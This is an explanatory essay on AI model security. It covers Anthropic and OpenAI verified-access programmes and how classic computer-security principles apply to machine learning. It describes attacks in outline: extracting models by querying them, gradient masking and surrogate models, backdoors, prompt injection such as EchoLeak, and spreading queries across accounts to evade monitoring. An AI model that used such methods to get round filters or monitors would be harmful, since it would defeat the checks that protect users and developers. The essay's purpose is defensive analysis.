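| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
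| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some models, but not Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, with fewer refusals on Astra and access to specialised models |

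All three of Anthropic's levels now include Mythos 5.2. None of the five levels removes every restriction. Anthropic, for example, prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and both companies warn that they may block some legitimate work by approved users.

Biologists have fewer options. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

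### What applicants have to disclose

An individual who applies to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* needs a paid plan and a physical identity document such as a passport, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it follows certain security practices.

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a document such as a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

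OpenAI asks organisations about their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the account they plan to use. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval at either company.

Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The programme was new and smaller then, but Anthropic still aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but it was missing that target because of high demand. Two days is a long time for a team responding to a break-in, so verification mostly helps those who apply before they need it.

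### Privacy, exclusion and stolen accounts

Verification creates a record of who uses a model for sensitive work. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to create and store a template of a user's face geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Anthropic also keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Keeping them can help detect an attack spread over several requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time can miss. But a security team's stored prompts may describe unfixed flaws in its own systems.

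Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that the 30 days match a period in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government, which makes safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". The framework covers models before release, so the match does not show that officials can read customers' prompts.

Anthropic's main response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Automated checks run there, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. The system was not yet generally available at the start of December, but eligible companies with existing zero-data-retention agreements could keep those agreements in the meantime. It does not help independent researchers who do not want to submit a passport.

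The objection that these programmes exclude people is harder to answer. Anthropic's programme isn't open to users of its free plan, and neither company lets individuals apply for the higher levels, however skilled they are. A new firm may be unable to produce a year-old registration. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and rejected applicants must wait seven days to reapply. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects that identity checks may improve security but reduce usability and access, and that some users may go elsewhere. If those users choose a service with weaker filters, the checks will have protected Anthropic's model without necessarily protecting anyone else.

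One response is to give users the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch, and cannot steer the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, and Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. Claude Security suits a hospital that wants its software fixed, but it does not help biologists and is less useful to a penetration tester, who may need a working exploit to convince a client that a flaw is serious.

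Verification makes account theft a bigger problem, since a verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. The campaigns to distil Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts suggest that some attackers will go to considerable trouble to get access. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a registered key or passkey, and disables passwords and emailed or texted codes for them. Reduced refusals are also off by default in its coding tool, so someone who gets into an open session does not automatically have them.

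Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to sign in, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will stop accepting these long-lived keys and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices controlled by the organisation.

These measures also make work harder for honest users. An individual Daybreak user who loses every registered key and recovery key may never get back into the account, and a small team may have to rewrite its software to sign in without API keys. The measures also protect only against outsiders. A verified employee with a clean record can still misuse the model, because an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do. The companies have to rely on the remaining filters and on monitoring to catch that person, and the monitoring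 depends on the same stored prompts that raise the privacy objection.

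## Which principles of computer security carry over to machine learning

Hardware keys, background checks and access logs protect accounts in much the same way whether the accounts give access to a language model or a payroll system. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their 1975 principles for systems like the payroll, in which a program checks who may open which file. Machine learning adds problems that this check does not catch. A model can reveal its parameters to a customer who is authorized to query it, and an agent can follow instructions in a stranger's email while using its owner's password. Researchers have therefore revisited the principles several times to see how much of the list still applies.

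### Four attempts to apply the principles

*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) uses all ten principles to evaluate two methods of training a model without exposing anyone's record. Papernot, a co-author, reviewed the same principles a year later for machine learning as a whole. McGraw and colleagues used a different list of ten, which Viega and McGraw had adapted from the original in 2001 for ordinary software.

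The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started from attacks instead. It wrote *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) by examining a typical project as an attacker would, from design to retirement. It published a revised edition, *Machine learning principles*, in May 2024, according to DataGuidance (2024). Its advice overlaps with the 1975 list without following it. The four differ most on these principles:

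| Principle | Abadi and colleagues | Papernot | McGraw and colleagues | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Difficult to apply | Withhold answers when confidence is low | Withhold them from untrusted users | Put fixed rules around the model to limit its effects |
| Separation of privilege | Difficult to apply, except perhaps in an outer layer | Divide data or duties among several parties | No separate entry | Require two people for sensitive steps where necessary |
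| Economy of mechanism | Neither method does well | Hard to achieve, though simple defences can beat elaborate ones | Machine learning seems to defy it | Keep the model's complexity in proportion to the data and the task |
| Open design | Both methods do well | Secrecy brings little benefit | Secrecy helps but should not be the only protection | Minimise what an adversary knows |

This disagreement arises partly because Abadi and colleagues examined training methods, while Papernot had a running service in mind. Those methods give everyone the same access to the result, so there is no request to refuse, whereas a running service can decline to answer.

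McGraw and colleagues complain that Papernot takes the viewpoint of someone operating a finished system and says very little about secure design. Yet much of their practical advice is the same as his, such as cutting off a system's access to its training data once training ends. Their adapted list of principles differs more. It adds privacy and defence in depth (using several protections so that one can catch what another misses). But it omits psychological acceptability, so an engineer could follow all ten principles and still build something that people cannot use correctly.

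### Principles that govern the system around the model

Least privilege, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege carry over well because a designer can apply them without understanding what the model has learned.

Least privilege carries over best. Claude Code's web version, for example, saves work to a code repository without holding the password. Papernot also suggests homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. A hospital could then send a scan to an outside provider, which would run its model without seeing the scan or the diagnosis. Restricting access to the training data protects less, since the trained model retains some of that data. Least privilege also cannot reduce the access that a task such as paying the shopkeeper's invoices requires.

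Fail-safe defaults work well when software can check permission against a list, as PyTorch's restricted loader does. Papernot proposes a version for models that keep learning while in use. Suppose the lender retrains its model every night on new loan records. It would train a candidate, compare it with the current model on held-back records, and discard both the candidate and the new records if the results had changed too much. An attacker who wanted the model to ignore savings would then have to poison the records gradually. But a recession could also change the results sharply, and the lender would then discard accurate records when it most needed them.

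The principle is harder to apply when a refusal depends on the model's confidence. For instance, the lender that withheld doubtful decisions revealed its model's weights by announcing the confidence limits it used.

Separation of privilege carries over in its original form, as when Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. The NCSC recommends a similar precaution for people who label training data. If vetting them all is impractical, the developer can divide the dataset so that none of them can access all of it.

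Papernot's main example is federated learning, in which each participant calculates an update to the model on their own data and sends only the update. This keeps each participant's data separate but doesn't require two parties to approve anything, so it is only loosely an instance of the principle. He also suggests combining models trained on independent data, so that an attacker who poisons one source controls only one vote. Independence matters because two filters trained on the same examples may miss the same attack.

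### Principles that carry over only in part

Complete mediation requires a check on every access. A conventional system looks up whether the user is allowed to access the file. A model service can make the same check, but knowing who sent a request is not enough to tell whether the answer will be harmful. EchoLeak worked because Copilot had permission to read the data it leaked.

The checker therefore has to judge what a request or an answer means, and it can be wrong. One such check withholds low-confidence answers, but Papernot notes that an attacker can often alter an input to raise the model's confidence, and that a stricter check usually blocks more legitimate inputs. CaMeL avoids some of this difficulty by checking where data came from, which software can record exactly, but it completes fewer tasks as a result.

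Abadi and colleagues describe another way to reduce the problem. If a training method protects people's records even from someone who can inspect the finished model, the developer doesn't have to restrict access to the model to protect those people's privacy, but still has to guard the original records.

Economy of mechanism relies on people being able to inspect a small design closely. Anyone can inspect the lending model's three parameters, but no one can read billions of parameters and confirm that they contain no backdoor. Papernot explains why the usual tools for checking software don't help much. These tools often measure what share of a program's lines a test has run. A neural network runs nearly all its lines for every input, because the lines only multiply and add tables of numbers. A test on a single photograph of a cat could therefore score almost 100 per cent while revealing very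 little about what the network does with other photographs. Testers can't try every input either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports the NCSC's warning that there could be billions of them.

The NCSC advises starting with simple, readable models and justifying anything more complex. A model that is too simple for its task makes mistakes in unusual cases, which attackers can exploit. One that is too complex for its training data behaves unpredictably on inputs the data do not cover, and may have spare capacity in which attackers can hide malware. The NCSC's advice is useful to a lender, which may find that a points table is accurate enough. It doesn't help much with a general-purpose assistant, because the developer can keep only the parts around the model simple. Safetensors, for example, is a simple file format for storing models of any size.

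Compromise recording also works better around the model than inside it. A log can show who opened a file of loan records that was later copied, but if someone copies the lending model with three queries, the log shows only three loan applications. Papernot wrote in 2018 that it was unclear how to distinguish such reconnaissance from legitimate use. He suggested looking for accounts that submit many records identical or very close to training records within a short time, since this may be an attempt at membership inference.

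The NCSC recommends logging queries and watching for unusual content, frequency and patterns. This helps to detect attacks that need thousands of queries, and to investigate an attack afterwards. It is less effective when the attacker spreads the queries across many accounts, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. Anthropic identified those campaigns by comparing accounts, which a service with less data or fewer staff might not be able to do.

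### Attack costs and shared models

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that work factor, the effort an attack requires, suited computers, but it suits query attacks rather well because researchers can count the queries. For example, returning labels instead of scores raises the number of queries needed to copy the lending model from three to about twenty. But the measured number is only for the best attack tried so far, and a better method can suddenly reduce it.

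An estimate of how hard a system is to attack also has to be based on the easiest attack. Papernot's example is CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Making them harder for models achieves little if an attacker can cheaply pay people to solve them. He adds that whoever has to commit first is usually at a disadvantage. A developer has to watermark a model before releasing it, and a thief can then study the model and try to remove the watermark. With a backdoor, the attacker has to commit first, by planting it before the defender starts to clean the model.

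Least common mechanism, the advice to share as little machinery as possible, carries over poorly. Training a large model is expensive, so its developer wants as many people as possible to use the same one. The NCSC warns that an attacker with access to one copy of a model may develop an attack that works on every product containing it. Developers can separate some of what surrounds the model, as Anthropic does when it offers the same model as Fable and Mythos with different safeguards. Papernot suggests going further by giving untrusted users a model that resists attack better and trusted users one that is cheaper to run or more accurate. This reduces sharing but leaves the developer with two models to test and maintain.

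### Open design and gradient masking

Papernot gives two reasons why a secret model is not much safer than a public one. First, an insider can leak the model, or someone can extract it from a device that contains it. Second, an attacker who can only query the model can still copy it and use the copy to prepare attacks on the original.

Gradient masking depends on attackers not doing this. Attackers often follow the gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defender can try to make it uninformative. In the lending model, the lender could replace the output p with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval. For the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.2), a tiny change in income or savings leaves the output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0) and doesn't show which way to move. An attack that follows gradients would fail, and the lender might conclude that the model was secure.

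But the lender has only hidden the weakness from one method of attack. The decision boundary has not moved, and savings of 0.3 still get the applicant approved. The attacker can make a copy of the model that does report p, find from the copy's gradient that savings count twice as much as income, and use that result against the original.

Masking can also be unintentional. Papernot describes a model trained on adversarial examples whose gradients were of little use for finding new ones, so it looked robust when researchers attacked it directly. Adversarial examples computed on a different model were more effective against it. Developers who had used only the direct attack would have overestimated their defence.

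The remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which testers know how the defence works and design attacks against it. For example, they would test a defence that changes gradients with attacks that don't use its gradients, and a filter that looks for suspicious words with requests that avoid those words. Athalye and colleagues reported in 2018 that published defences for image classifiers failed against attacks adapted to them, and Nasr and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for recent language model defences. The Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classifier also performed much better in its original tests than against attacks that other researchers designed later.

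A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks, even a large set, is therefore weak evidence of security. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw objects to the same mistake in tests of language models, the idea that engineers can try known attacks on a new system and declare it secure if none succeeds. Adaptive tests do not prove security either, since the testers may have missed the best attack. But they eliminate many defences that would fail as soon as an attacker studied them, and they are much easier to carry out when the design is public.

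### What to publish and what to keep secret

The NCSC's advice to minimise an adversary's knowledge seems to contradict all this. The NCSC says that attacks often begin with reconnaissance, and that details of a model's structure, performance and training data can help the attacker. Suppose the lender announces that it built its model by further training a particular public one. An attacker can download the public model, develop attacks against it or a similarly adapted copy, and try them on the lender's model. The attacks are more likely to transfer because the models share an origin.

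The NCSC also recommends giving different users different amounts of detail. An ordinary customer might see only a classification, an engineer might need more, and an administrator diagnosing errors might need exact scores. For people who need to understand the output but are not fully trusted, the service could show a chart on a screen instead of numbers that a program can collect. They could still notice that a model was malfunctioning, but it would be much harder for them to automate thousands of queries.

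None of this means relying on secrecy. The NCSC tells developers to weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks, and the 2024 edition endorses wider software guidance that calls for "radical transparency and accountability". McGraw and colleagues similarly call secrecy a sound strategy that should not be the only mechanism.

A developer can avoid most of the conflict between openness and security by separating the method of defence from the secrets it protects. The developer can publish the method and its test results so that others can look for flaws, while keeping passwords, signing keys, personal data and, if it wishes, the model's parameters confidential. Anthropic did roughly this when it invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers. The test was useful even though the classifiers' weights were not public.

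Separating a public design from a secret key works in machine learning only if the defence would still hold after an attacker obtained the parameters, because weights make a poor key. A good key is random and using it reveals nothing about it, whereas weights have to produce useful answers, and every answer reveals some information about them. An attacker also doesn't need to recover the weights exactly. A key with one wrong digit is useless, but a copy of a model that agrees with the original 99 per cent of the time is good enough for finding adversarial examples.

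Stolen weights are also difficult to replace, unlike a stolen password, which the lender can change to a new random one within minutes. The lender would have to retrain the lending model, and any accurate replacement must still reflect that savings predict repayment better than income does. The new weights would be close to the old ones, so most of what the thief had learned would still be true. A competitor with similar loan records might arrive at similar weights without stealing anything.

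There are still good reasons to keep weights confidential, such as protecting an investment or preventing someone from removing a model's safeguards. But a lender that relies only on the secrecy of its weights for security is vulnerable after three queries.

Some information fits neither category neatly. The name of the public model that the lender adapted is part of the design, and an auditor may need it to check for known flaws, but it also helps an attacker. The lender could disclose the name to the auditor but not the public. The separation doesn't help much with the scoring rule either, because applicants have a right to understand how the lender applied it to them, and what they learn may be enough to game it.

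### Differential privacy and what its guarantee covers

Differential privacy satisfies open design better than the other defences for models, because its protection does not depend on what the attacker knows. Papernot gives the standard definition. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

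ε limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. Suppose an attacker thinks a neighbour's record is equally likely to be in the training data or not. However long they study the finished model, they can be at most 52.5 per cent sure that the record was included if ε is 0.1, 73 per cent sure if ε is 1, and 99.3 per cent sure if ε is 5. An ε of 5 therefore barely limits the attacker, and a developer who advertises differential privacy without stating ε has told users very little about how well their records are protected.

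Randomised response, an old survey technique, shows where the guarantee of differential privacy comes from. A lender asks people whether they have ever missed a payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Everyone, including the lender, can know the procedure, because each person's protection comes from coin tosses that nobody else sees.

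The disadvantage is that the lender's estimate is less accurate. If 30 people out of 100 have missed a payment, 40 will say "yes" on average. The lender can work back from 40 to 30, but its estimate will typically be off by about 9. A trusted organisation that collected the true answers and added random noise once, to the total, could offer the same ε with a typical error of about 1.3. This is why Abadi and colleagues find shared mechanisms attractive for privacy, even though such mechanisms conflict with the principle of least common mechanism.

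Both of their methods rely on a trusted organisation of this kind. In noisy stochastic gradient descent, the training software limits how far any single example can move the model's parameters and adds noise to each adjustment. The idea is simple, but it changes the central step of training, and Abadi and colleagues compare making this change to open-heart surgery.

The other method, PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), does not change the training procedure itself. The developer divides the private records into separate groups and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the labels of new, non-private examples, the developer adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. After the student is trained, the developer can delete the teachers. PATE has more parts than noisy training, but its protection is easier to understand.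 If 100 teachers with no training pictures in common all label a picture as a cat, no single training picture is likely to have determined that label.

Many such methods weaken the guarantee slightly by adding a second number, δ, roughly the probability that the limit fails. Abadi and colleagues observe that such a failure harms privacy rather than accuracy, so the method does not fail safely. The failure might even reveal a few training records outright, and nobody had planned a way to detect this. They leave open whether this is a real danger of their methods or only a shortcoming of the theory.

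The security of a model's answers has no definition as precise as the one for privacy, which requires that one record make little difference. Papernot can state only an informal requirement, that the model should answer correctly on every valid input and do nothing besides its intended task. Expressing this mathematically would mean specifying every valid input and the right answer to each. People can't do that for a task such as recognising cats, which is why they use machine learning for it.

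Privacy also fits well with the ordinary aim of training, since a model that depends heavily on one person's record has probably memorised it instead of learning something general. In later work on PATE, Papernot and others accepted a label only when the teacher models agreed strongly, which improved both privacy and accuracy. Adversarial training, by contrast, has so far often made models worse on ordinary inputs. The privacy guarantee covers only the training records and does not prevent people from copying or gaming the model.

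### When the principles conflict

Psychological acceptability carries over with little change, because people still bypass protection that annoys them and misuse protection they do not understand. It also conflicts with several other principles. Under complete mediation, an agent would ask its user to approve every action, but in Anthropic's experiment people approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. PyTorch's fail-safe default led flair's developers to turn the protection off for all their users.

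A designer can sometimes make a system both secure and easy to use. PATE came partly from Saltzer and Schroeder's remark that people make fewer mistakes when a mechanism matches their idea of what they want to protect. Explaining a refusal can also make it easier for users to accept, but the explanation may help an attacker.

Defence in depth conflicts with simplicity. McGraw and colleagues illustrate defence in depth with a bank, where a robber who gets past the cameras still faces guards, bulletproof glass and a vault. They concede that adding controls to an already complicated system seems to work against keeping it simple, and they call the balance tricky. Each added layer can also contain mistakes or block legitimate work.

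Suppose a service uses three filters, each of which catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate requests. If their errors are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, and about 3 per cent of legitimate requests are blocked. If all three have learned to miss the same attacks, one attack in ten still gets through, and the filters may still block about 3 per cent of legitimate requests. A third filter of the same kind is then not worth adding. A layer that works differently, such as a sandbox behind a filter, is more likely to be worth the added complexity.

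Sources disagree about ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. Papernot and the NCSC see them as a way to improve security, while McGraw and colleagues would weigh them against a simpler algorithm that engineers understand better. Ensembles work well in PATE because the teacher models share no training records. They are a less reliable defence against adversarial examples because different models tend to make many of the same errors.

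Compromise recording conflicts with privacy and least privilege. To investigate an attack on its model, the lender needs a record of the queries, which contain applicants' incomes and savings. Papernot warns that attackers will target the logs themselves. The lender can restrict who reads the logs and delete them after a fixed period, but a patient attacker may spread queries over a longer period.
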